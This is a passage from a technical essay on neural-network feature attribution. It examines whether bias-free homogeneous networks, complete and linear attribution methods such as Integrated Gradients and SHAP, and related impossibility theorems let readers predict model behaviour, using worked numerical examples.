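Hesse and colleagues designed their method for training with an attribution prior, and they tested this use in the medical-survey experiment. The network predicted whether a person would be alive ten years later. To imitate scarce data, they trained it on 200 random samples of 100 people, with a penalty that encouraged it to rely on few features. Their method led to better predictions than the other methods that use one gradient evaluation. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that samples its baselines from the data, needed about 32 such baseline samples to match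 it and did slightly better with more.

Removing the biases alone hardly affected the predictions in this experiment, possibly because the features are one-hot. If everyone belongs to exactly one category of an attribute, the features for that attribute always add up to 1. A bias-free network can therefore add them to get a constant, and use it wherever an ordinary network would use a bias. This makes the result weak evidence about data without such a constant.

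Two later benchmarks compared attributions across networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species with five parts each, such as a beak and a tail. They could remove a part cleanly and measure how much the logit fell. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so that the altered images weren't unfamiliar. Three scores from 0 to 1 summarize the results:

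| Network and method | Relevant parts | Size of effects | Right class | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, Input×Gradient | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bias-free ResNet-50, one gradient | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The benchmark's first score, completeness, measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that matter and no others. It is unrelated to the axiom of the same name. The third score measures whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

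The second score comes closest to the 2021 argument, because it compares how the parts rank by attribution and by actual effect. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, so 0.60 and 0.59 correspond to average rank correlations of only 0.20 and 0.18. The difference between the two scores is smaller than the variation Hesse and colleagues found between two training runs of the same network. Removing the biases therefore made the attributions much better than those of Input×Gradient on an ordinary network, but about as good at predicting effects as those of Integrated Gradients.

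Hesse and colleagues ran the same kind of test on real photographs in their 2024 benchmark. They divided each image into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time, and correlated the resulting drops in the logit with the patches' attributions. Before the test, they fine-tuned every network on images with a missing patch. Removing batch normalization from ResNet-50 raised the score of every attribution method they examined, and removing the remaining biases raised almost all the scores further. The same changes raised the scores of almost all methods on VGG-16.

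This is the best evidence that removing biases makes attributions more predictive. But less accurate networks in the benchmark tended to have higher scores, so some of the improvement may come from the bias-free network computing something simpler.

A different restriction on the network had a much larger effect. On the standard ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored 0.196, and the best method that works on any network scored 0.255. BagNet-33, which classifies an image by applying a linear classifier to features from small patches, scored 0.797. It is close to an additive model with one term per patch, and for additive models attributions do predict the effect of resetting a feature. BagNet-33 was also less accurate, classifying 64.21% of images correctly before fine-tuning.

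### What the contrast test measures

In another experiment from 2021, Hesse and colleagues multiplied every ImageNet validation image by a number below 1 to reduce its contrast. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the bias-free version's stayed the same. This experiment is the basis for their remark that bias-free networks behave more predictably.

The constant accuracy follows from the proof that a bias-free network's output scales with its input, so the experiment's new result is that the ordinary network does much worse. But neither network was trained on low-contrast images, and such training might have helped the ordinary one.

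The guarantee is also narrower than the word "contrast" may suggest, because the scaling applies to images after the average color has been subtracted. Suppose the average pixel value is 0.5 and a pixel has the value 0.8, so the network receives 0.3. Reducing the contrast to 30% changes this to 0.09. If less light instead reduces every pixel to 30% of its value, the pixel becomes 0.24 and the network receives 0.24 − 0.5 = −0.26. The dimmer photograph's input is not a scaled version of the original input, so homogeneity doesn't predict how the network will classify it.

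Nor do developers have to remove the biases to get this behavior. For any network G, with or without biases, they can define

F(x) = |x| · G(x/|x|),

where |x| is the length of the input and F(0) = 0. Multiplying x by a positive α leaves x/|x| unchanged and multiplies |x| by α, so F is nonnegatively homogeneous. If G is a classifier, this amounts to giving every image the same overall contrast before classifying it. Removing the biases is therefore one way to build in homogeneity, and the accuracy it costs isn't necessarily the price of homogeneity itself.

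### Denoisers and unfamiliar noise levels

The most impressive results for bias-free networks are in removing noise from photographs. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images with random noise of various strengths and tested them on stronger noise. In one example, the noise had a standard deviation of up to 10 in training and 90 in testing, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The ordinary network performed badly, but the bias-free one performed about as well as the best methods of the time. They found the same pattern with four network designs and many training ranges.

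Their analysis also suggests why the ordinary networks failed. Near a noisy image y, a ReLU network's output is

f(y) = A·y + b,

where A is the matrix of slopes and b is the combined effect of all the biases. Both depend on the linear region that contains y. Mohan and colleagues found that b was small at the noise levels used in training and grew rapidly beyond them, just where the performance collapsed. Without biases, b is zero. Each output pixel is then a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, and the weights they examined formed local averages. As the noise increased, the averages covered larger areas but still respected the boundaries between objects.

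Homogeneity alone doesn't explain the success at new noise levels. If a network can handle noise of strength 10, homogeneity guarantees that it can handle strength 90 on an image whose pixel values are nine times as large. The test images had ordinary pixel values, so the noise was nine times stronger relative to the image. The network may have succeeded because photographs contain many areas with little contrast, such as the sky. Such an area with weak noise looks roughly like a scaled-down version of a more varied area with strong noise, so a homogeneous network can apply what it learned from one to the other.

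*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) extended the approach to a more recent design. The network has about 820,000 parameters and was trained on noise up to strength 64. At strength 200, it raised image quality from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels, where higher values mean a closer match to the clean image. Quality fell smoothly as the noise increased.

Markou also measured how nearly homogeneous the trained network D was, using the relative error

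|D(αy) − αD(y)| / |αD(y)|.

The error was exactly zero when α was a power of two, because computers can multiply by powers of two without rounding. It was below 0.0001 for other values, such as 0.3 and 3.7. Adding a single layer normalization, which divides by a statistic of the current input, increased the error to about 0.9.

The evidence that homogeneity caused the good results at high noise is weaker. Markou tested one trained network and didn't vary its components separately. Markou acknowledges that the natural control would be the same network with biases and standard normalization. The procedure also set pixel values above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0 before the network received the images. This clipping made the task easier, by 2.23 decibels on one test set at noise strength 50. It also makes the whole procedure nonhomogeneous, even though the network is homogeneous. For example,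 doubling a pixel of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is then clipped to 1.

### Why transformers do not scale

Many current language models have no biases in their linear layers, yet they aren't homogeneous, mainly because they use normalization. A common type, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers by its root mean square, the square root of the average of the squares. For the list (1, 7), the root mean square is 5 and the result is (0.2, 1.4). For (2, 14), it is 10 and the result is the same. Doubling the input doesn't change the output, so RMSNorm is homogeneous of degree 0.

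Batch normalization in a trained network divides by a fixed number, so developers can make it homogeneous of degree 1 by removing its additive constants, as Mohan and colleagues did. RMSNorm, layer normalization and group normalization compute the divisor from each new input, so removing the constants doesn't make them homogeneous of degree 1.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, adds the output of each block of layers back to the block's input. Normalization usually comes first within the block, so the block's output has degree 0 while its input has degree 1. Suppose one number in the input is 3 and the block adds 1, for a total of 4. If the whole input doubles, the block still adds 1 and the total is 7. If it doubles again, the total is 13. The first doubling multiplies the total by 1.75 and the second by about 1.86. Because these factors differ, the sum has no degree.

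Activation functions can also break homogeneity. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, outputs about 0.84 for an input of 1 and 1.95 for an input of 2, which is more than double. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (Thiry and Guth, 2024) describes a combined classifier and denoiser that has no biases but uses GELU and group normalization. The paper cites Mohan and colleagues' result that a bias-free denoiser's output equals its slopes times its input, but that result requires homogeneity, so it doesn't apply to this network. The network classified 68.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 69.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18, but its training task was also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing biases.

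Even if a language model were homogeneous, its users could predict little from that, because they can't scale its numerical inputs. These inputs are the embeddings of words or parts of words, and users can't type a word that means the same as "bridge" but has twice its embedding.

### An exact linear account of one output

If a network is homogeneous of degree 0, Euler's theorem implies that the products of its inputs and their slopes sum to zero, whatever the output is. At (1, 7), for example, the first output of RMSNorm is 0.2 and its slopes are 0.196 and −0.028, but 1 · 0.196 + 7 · (−0.028) = 0. This is one reason Input×Gradient isn't complete for transformers.

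Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gets around this by computing different slopes. Golden runs the model on a text and records three things: the divisors in the normalization layers, the nonlinear factors in the activation functions, and the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. Treating these as constants makes the rest of the computation linear in the input embeddings. The slopes of this frozen version form what Golden calls the detached Jacobian, with one matrix Jᵢ for each input embedding xᵢ, and the model's output is

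y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ.

Golden tested this on six families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The sum reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary slopes did not. Golden also found that, for the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in the matrices corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and to possible next words such as "most" on the output side.

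The equation is exact only at the input for which Golden computed it, because the divisors, factors and attention weights change with the input. In the RMSNorm example, the frozen version always divides by 5. It correctly gives (0.2, 1.4) at (1, 7), but at (2, 14) it gives (0.4, 2.8), while the real output is still (0.2, 1.4). The ordinary slopes do predict the effects of small changes, but they don't add up to the output.

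In a homogeneous ReLU network, a single list of slopes both accounts for the output and predicts changes in it, wherever slopes exist. The 2021 paper could have stressed this advantage more. In a transformer, a reader has to choose which of the two the slopes should do.

Exact agreement at a single input is also a weak test, because many different matrices turn one given list of numbers into another, and most of them have nothing to do with how the model works. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own components. They correctly give the output that would result if an experimenter changed the input while holding the frozen quantities fixed, which can be done. But holding those quantities fixed alters the model, and most people who ask what would happen if a word were different are asking about the original model.

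### Exact attributions without homogeneity

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, restrict graph neural networks in another way, making the output a polynomial in the input features. These networks take data made up of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Feng, Yang and colleagues replace ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned, and normalization with multiplication by learned constants.

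Integrated Gradients can therefore be computed exactly with a few gradient evaluations. Each block of layers at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so a network with L blocks has degree at most 2ᴸ. Along the line from baseline to input, each component of the gradient is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates such polynomials exactly from their values at 2ᴸ⁻¹ suitably chosen points. The four-block networks in the experiments need eight points.

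With one block, a single point is enough. For example, if F(x) = x + x², the input is 3 and the baseline is 1, then the slope, 1 + 2x, is 5 at the midpoint, 2. Multiplying this slope by the distance from the baseline to the input, also 2, gives an attribution of 10, which is exactly F(3) − F(1) = 12 − 2.

The polynomial networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Their accuracy was less than one percentage point lower on four of the five datasets and 0.7 points higher on the fifth, although they trained for at least twice as long on three of the five. Unlike the bias-free approach, the polynomial approach works with any baseline.

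But the attributions don't scale with the input. If we double the input and baseline in the example to 6 and 2, the attribution becomes 42 − 6 = 36 rather than doubling to 20. Attributions can be fast and exact without nonnegative homogeneity, so a reader who wants the axiom for the sake of prediction needs a reason other than speed and exactness. Feng and colleagues point out that computing the integral exactly doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches what a person would recognize as the true reasons.

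### Changing the model to suit the explanation

All these designs change the network to be explained, which is a strong objection if someone has to explain an existing network. An auditor who examines a bank's model can't replace it with a bias-free version, because the replacement may treat some applicants differently. The objection is weaker if the developers plan to use the bias-free network itself, because the explanation is then about the model that makes the decisions. The developers only have to decide whether the advantages are worth the loss of accuracy.

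Keeping the biases but ignoring them in the explanation isn't a good alternative. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), which describes image classifiers designed to be easier to explain, reports that in some versions the biases made up most of the difference between the scores of the two leading labels. For this reason, its final designs have no biases.

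But one can also keep the biases and list their contribution, as Etmann and colleagues' formula does. This amounts to treating the biases as weights on an extra input c that always equals 1. The network ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) becomes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − c), and its Input×Gradient attributions at (2, 1) become (4, −1, −1), which sum to the output. Later layers can pass c along, so any ReLU network with biases is equivalent to a bias-free network with one more input. The bias-free network is homogeneous in this larger set of inputs, but that doesn't help predict the original network, because doubling c would mean doubling the original's biases.

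Networks without biases can also compute constants from their input. B-cos networks, as Hesse and colleagues describe them, receive each color value x together with 1 − x, and a layer can add the two to get 1. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* found that some models without explicit biases used the edges of the image to compute a constant. A network's output might therefore scale with its encoded input but not with the original color values.

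Another problem is that the absolute size of the input matters in many tasks. Suppose a bias-free network predicts a drug's effect from the dose alone. For positive doses, only functions of the form F(x) = cx, with c constant, satisfy F(αx) = αF(x), so the network can't represent a dose too small to work or an effect that levels off. Adding the patient's weight as a second feature doesn't solve this. If the effect depends on the dose per kilogram, doubling both features should leave it unchanged, but a homogeneous network would double its prediction.

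Classifiers have a similar limitation. Suppose a classifier's only input is the difference between a patient's temperature and 37 °C, and it has to choose between "low", "normal" and "high". Multiplying the input by a positive number never changes which label scores highest, so 37.1 °C must get the same label as 41 °C. The network can switch labels at 37 °C, but it can't label only a range of temperatures around that point as "normal".

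Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a bias-free network always outputs zero when its input is zero, and that this may be a problem. They advise developers to check first whether their network can do without biases. In the temperature example, developers could use a one-hot feature for each range of temperatures. The network could then learn the three labels without biases, but multiplying its input by 2 would no longer correspond to any change in the patient's temperature.

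## Do complete and linear attributions predict local behaviour?

Most networks in use have biases, and people often explain them with methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP computes Shapley values, usually filling in absent features with values drawn from a dataset. If completeness and linearity help readers predict a model, these attributions should at least show whether the output will rise or fall when a feature increases slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for many kinds of model, the attributions can predict this no better than random guessing.

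### Two models with one attribution

Consider two models of a single feature z, with baseline 0 and input 1. The first is f(z) = z. The second, g(z), equals 3z until it reaches 1.5 at z = 0.5, then falls with slope −1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution of z | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the whole change in output between the baseline and the input, which is 1 for both models. But a slight increase in z raises the output of f and lowers that of g, and a reader who sees only the output and the attribution can't tell which model they have.

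Bilodeau and colleagues describe the reader's task as a statistical test. The reader sees an attribution and chooses between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises with z near the input or that it falls. Sensitivity is the probability that the reader answers "rises" when the output rises, and specificity is the probability that they answer "falls" when it falls. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A reader who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

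The theorem states that, under two assumptions about the models and the baseline, no way of reading complete and linear attributions beats this kind of guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In the example, suppose a reader who sees an attribution of 1 answers "rises" with probability p. This probability is the same for both models, because the attribution is the same. The sensitivity can't be more than p, since f rises, and the specificity can't be more than 1 − p, since g falls, so their sum is at most 1.

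The theorem also applies to other uses of attributions. One is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph. If the model levels off before the input, z can have a positive attribution even though small changes to z there have no effect. Conversely, if the model rises to 1 at z = 0.5 and returns to 0 at z = 1, z has an attribution of 0 even though the slope at the input is −2. Another use is recourse, which means finding what a person could change to get a better decision. If g were a credit score, its attribution would mislead an applicant, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of a score already at its highest.

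### What completeness and linearity each contribute

The attribution in the example fails to predict behaviour near 1 because it is complete and its baseline is far away. Completeness makes the attribution equal the total change from 0 to 1, and the change near 1 is only part of that. If we move the baseline to 0.9, the attribution is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for f and 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 for g, and both signs are right. Gradient, which isn't complete, gives 1 for f and −1 for g.

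Linearity extends the problem to many features. Bilodeau and colleagues use a feature-wise definition: in an additive model, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), the attribution of feature j must equal its attribution in fⱼ alone. By completeness, this is the change in fⱼ between the baseline and the input. With 20 features, choosing either f or g for each term gives about a million models. These cover every possible pattern of rising and falling outputs, yet every feature has an attribution of 1 in all of them.

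This definition differs from the general linearity axiom that Hesse and colleagues cite. It covers only sums of one-feature functions, but for these sums it also forbids one feature's attribution from depending on another feature's term. The general axiom doesn't forbid this, as an artificial method for two features shows:

a₁ = ½(F(x) − F(x′)) + ∂F/∂x₁ and a₂ = ½(F(x) − F(x′)) − ∂F/∂x₁.

These attributions are complete, and they satisfy the general axiom because every term in them is linear in the model. Half the difference between them is the slope in x₁, so a reader can tell whether the output rises or falls with x₁. The method is a poor one, since it changes the second feature's attribution for reasons unrelated to that feature. But it shows that the general axiom and completeness together don't rule out local prediction. The theorem also requires each attribution to depend only on its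 own feature's term. In the earlier result on additive models, this followed from sensitivity (b).

The theorem makes two mild assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine a given behavior near the input with piecewise linear behavior farther away, as neural networks easily can. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighborhood the question is about. In the example, the neighborhood can be any interval around 1 that stays above 0.5.

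*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem is about what readers can infer from methods that have them.

### How often attributions mislead

The theorem is about the worst case, and g might be a kind of model that developers rarely train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove an average-case result. For a simple family of polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. A random guess would be wrong half the time, so attributions could still be of some use.

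How often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs depends heavily on the family of models. For example, suppose the models are az + bz², where a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean 0. With the baseline 0 and the input 1, the attribution is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b. These have opposite signs only about 10% of the time. Knowing how far to trust the sign of an attribution would require knowing how trained networks typically behave between the baseline and the input, which no axiom specifies.

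Bilodeau and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients and SHAP on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. The methods often did little better than random guessing, so the failures aren't confined to models built for a proof.

SHAP was more informative in a later experiment, which tested a different kind of change. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. It switches features off in 100 sentences and compares the effects with two sets of attributions, one computed for each sentence and one averaged over many. The sentence-specific attributions were better at predicting the direction of the effects. They also seemed better at predicting which features mattered most,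 but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence. Switching a feature off is more like returning it to a baseline than changing it slightly, so the result is compatible with the theorem.

A defender of complete attributions can similarly argue that the attribution of 1 is correct for both f and g, because each model's output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. On this view, the mistake is using a comparison with a distant baseline to predict the effect of a small change. This is a good defense of the methods, but anyone who makes it accepts that the axioms don't justify such predictions.

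### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They show that this can work better than many attribution methods that are more complex. For example, we can find out whether the output rises when z goes from 1 to 1.1 by evaluating the model at those two points. Integrated Gradients needs many more evaluations and may still not give the answer, as f and g show.

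Some questions need more evaluations, such as whether a model responds to a feature anywhere near the input. If 5% of the nearby values would reveal a response, the probability that n random trials all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which is below 5% for n = 60. If only one value in a million would reveal a response, 60 trials would almost certainly miss it. Repeated evaluation therefore can't prove that a feature has no effect, but the probability of missing one is easy to calculate given an assumption about how common the responses are.

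Running the model, like having an exact copy of it, gives a reader answers but no rule they could apply themselves. It also requires access, which a rejected loan applicant usually doesn't have. But an auditor with access and a definite question has little reason to infer the answer from attributions when they can observe it by running the model.

### What a reader must already know about the model

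The theorem does not cover linear models. If F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, each attribution is wⱼ times the difference between feature j and its baseline. A reader who knows that the model is linear can divide by this difference to get the weight, and then predict the effect of any change. Knowing that a model never decreases as a feature rises would also rule out g, but it wouldn't show how steep the model is at the input.

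Günther, Szabados and colleagues study this dependence on prior knowledge in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They start with all the models in a class that give the observed output at the input x. The explanation narrows this set to the models that also have that explanation at x. They call the explanation informative if, for large enough random samples of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of outputs that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out some behavior in a tiny neighborhood of x is enough to meet it.

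Gradient explanations don't meet even this standard for the class of all differentiable models, or for the class of all polynomials, because one can bend a model in an arbitrarily small neighborhood of x to give it any slope there without changing its output at any of the sampled inputs. Limiting how steep the models can be doesn't help, but also limiting how fast their slopes can change makes gradient explanations informative. So although Gradient separates f from g, it has the same underlying problem, which is that a slope at one point doesn't predict anything at a distance without some restriction on the model.

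The results for SHAP are similar. It is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. Günther and colleagues prove that it is also uninformative for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth, even though attributions for additive models exactly predict the effects of resetting features. The two results are consistent because they concern different inputs. After a reset, the remaining features keep exactly their old values. A random new input almost never shares an exact value with the old one, and a deep enough tree can treat each old value as a special case. Günther and colleagues also show that their negative results hold even when the reader has explanations for any finite number of inputs.

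"Informative" is a much weaker standard than "accurate". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) found in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that SHAP can give misleading values even for regression models with limited steepness. Restricting the models can ensure that an explanation rules something out, but readers may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Another response is to change the method. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distant baseline with small random changes around the input, so that the attributions depend mainly on nearby behaviour. It measures how much the variance of the output falls when a feature keeps its actual value, and averages this over combinations of the other features as the Shapley value does. Gajewski and colleagues report that it outperforms SHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data.

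However, variance doesn't distinguish rising from falling outputs. For a linear model with independent random changes, the attribution of feature i is −wᵢ² times the variance of its changes, so it is the same for wᵢ = 2 and wᵢ = −2. With small changes around z = 1, f and g therefore get almost the same attribution again. The method can show that z matters near the input, but not whether to raise or lower it. It also satisfies the feature-wise definition of linearity, but it fails the general axiom because doubling a model's output quadruples the attributions.

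### Related conflicts between desirable properties

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already found a conflict between completeness and local behavior. They consider piecewise linear models and a property they call weak dependence: the attributions may depend on which linear region the input is in, but not on where it lies in that region. For example, suppose the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives:

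| Input | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But the ranking of the features changes between inputs, because a different share of the line from the baseline to each input lies in the other region.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a list of one number per feature can't, in general, satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. They define completeness more loosely than usual, requiring only that the attributions and the input determine the output. Even so, a linear function of n features has n weights and a constant, and n attributions can't encode all n + 1 numbers. They solve this by giving each bias in the network an attribution as well. They note in their supplement that the conflict doesn't arise for ReLU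 networks without biases, where the slopes and the feature values determine the output.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, describe a conflict between recourse and continuity. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions point toward a change that the person can make and that helps them enough, whenever such a change exists. They also want the method to be continuous, so that similar people get similar advice. They prove that for some continuous models no method can have both properties.

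Their simplest example is f(x) = x², where a person wants to raise the output by a certain amount. Someone far to the left of zero must move left, and someone far to the right must move right. A continuous attribution must therefore change from negative to positive, passing through zero somewhere in between. A person at that point could still benefit from moving in one direction or the other, but the attribution indicates neither.

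Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical version, in which a website rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For a picture with no contrast, making either one brighter would help, but Gradient and Integrated Gradients assign zero to every pixel.

Removing the biases doesn't resolve this conflict, because the same argument applies to |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which needs no biases. The conflict does disappear for some simple models, such as a continuous classifier that accepts any mixture of two inputs it accepts. If a person wants this classifier to accept them, the attribution can point to the nearest acceptable input, which is unique and moves smoothly as the person's features change.

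Caraker and colleagues prove a result about retraining that resembles the argument with f and g. When two features are strongly correlated, training the same kind of model twice can produce one model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. A ranking of the features that stays the same for both models must therefore be wrong about one model, unless it reports a tie. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Each attribution may be correct for its own model, but a bank that retrains its model can't assume that last year's explanation still holds.

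### What homogeneity changes

The model g isn't nonnegatively homogeneous, since its output falls from 1.5 to 1 when z doubles from 0.5 to 1. For positive z, a homogeneous model of one feature has the form cz, so two such models that agree at z = 1 agree at every positive input. A class that contains only homogeneous models therefore excludes pairs like f and g, and isn't rich enough for the theorem.

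For models with several features, Euler's theorem leads to a rule for predicting outputs. What follows is a derivation, not a published finding. On a homogeneous model with slopes at x, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals Input×Gradient, so dividing an attribution by its feature's value recovers the slope:

∂F/∂xᵢ = aᵢ / xᵢ, if xᵢ is not zero.

In a bias-free ReLU network, the output at any other input y in the same linear region is the sum of these slopes times the new feature values:

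F(y) = a₁ · (y₁/x₁) + … + aₙ · (yₙ/xₙ).

A reader can apply this rule without calculating the slopes. If a feature triples, its attribution triples, and the new output is the new sum of the attributions. For F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), the attributions are (4, −1). If x₂ rises from 1 to 3, its attribution becomes −3 and the predicted output is 4 − 3 = 1, which equals F(2, 3). The rule covers many more changes than scaling the whole input, because each feature can change by a different factor.

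The rule fails for networks with biases. For B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), Integrated Gradients gives (8/3, −2/3) at (2, 1). Dividing the attributions by the feature values gives 4/3 and −2/3, but the actual slopes are 2 and −1. If x₂ doubles, the rule predicts an output of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, while the true output is 1.

Even for homogeneous networks, the rule holds only within the linear region, and the attributions don't show where that region ends. If x₂ rises to 5 in the first example, the rule predicts 4 − 5 = −1, but the output is 0 because the ReLU outputs 0 once x₂ reaches 4. The region can also differ between models with the same attributions. Adding the term 10 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to F leaves its attributions at (2, 1) unchanged, but the rule fails as soon as x₂ passes 2.

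The range can be arbitrarily small. With two or more features, we can change a homogeneous model's slopes at x by altering the model only inside a narrow cone around the ray from zero through x. The new slopes must still give the right output at x, but can otherwise take any values. We can make the cone narrow enough to exclude any finite sample of inputs that aren't on the ray. By Günther and colleagues' standard, the recovered slopes are therefore uninformative for the class of all homogeneous models. They suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable they are. In the first example, it would be enough to add that the attributions hold for x₂ up to 4 while x₁ stays at 2.

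A feature with the value zero is a separate problem, because its attribution is zero whatever its slope. At (1, 0), the networks ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) both output 2 and have attributions of (2, 0). Raising x₂ lowers the output of one and raises that of the other, but as with f and g, the reader can't tell from the attributions which network does which. Zero-valued features are common in practice. Most features in one-hot data are zero, and so are black pixels if the developers code black as zero.

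The recovery of slopes also depends on the method and the baseline. Consider the bias-free network

K(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 4 · ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

When x₂ is 1, K has the same output as g for every x₁ from 0 to 2, so the second feature plays the part of a bias. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and three complete attributions are possible:

| Method | Baseline | Attributions | Slopes at (1, 1) |
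|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

Only Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline gets the slopes right. The other two give x₁ a positive attribution even though raising x₁ lowers the output. All three satisfy completeness and linearity, and K is homogeneous, so these conditions don't guarantee that attributions predict local behaviour. The derivation works for the zero baseline because the path from zero to the input follows the ray along which the slopes are constant.

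Gradient gives the slopes directly for any ReLU network, with or without biases, even for features that are zero. A reader who has these slopes and the output can make every prediction that the rule allows. For B, they would correctly predict that doubling x₂ lowers the output from 2 to 1.

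## Other ways to require that an explanation predict

Suppose a model takes a patient's temperature and outputs 1 above 38 degrees and 0 otherwise. This rule fully explains the model, because a reader can use it to predict the response to any change in temperature without running the model. But explanations of this kind don't add or scale. If we add a second model with a threshold of 39, the sum outputs 0, 1 or 2, and adding the two thresholds does not explain it. If the temperature doubles from 20 to 40, the output changes from 0 to 1, but the explanation stays the same.

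The example shows that not all explanations need the two axioms, and this isn't just because the explanation is a sentence rather than a list of numbers. We could shorten the sentence to the number 38, which is just as useful to someone who knows that the model has a threshold. Doubling the model's output or the input would leave this number at 38, whereas the axioms would require 76. But 38 is not the temperature's contribution to the output, so it isn't an attribution, and the example doesn't refute the claim that attributions need the axioms.

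An attribution is less useful for this model. At 39 degrees, with a baseline of 37, completeness gives the temperature an attribution of 1, which doesn't show where the output changes. Some explanation methods do produce rules. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) mentions Anchors, which explains predictions with if-then rules.

We can find out whether attributions must satisfy the axioms by looking at requirements that connect attributions to the model's responses without mentioning linearity or homogeneity.

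### Matching the effects of removing features

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a requirement called sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

sum of aᵢ over the features in S = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to 0).

Sensitivity-n requires an explanation to predict the change in output only when exactly n features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. When n is 1, each attribution must equal the drop in output when its feature alone is set to zero. The occlusion method computes these drops.

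For F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, removing x₂ raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires the attributions (3, −1), which sum to 2, but sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 3, so no attribution can satisfy both.

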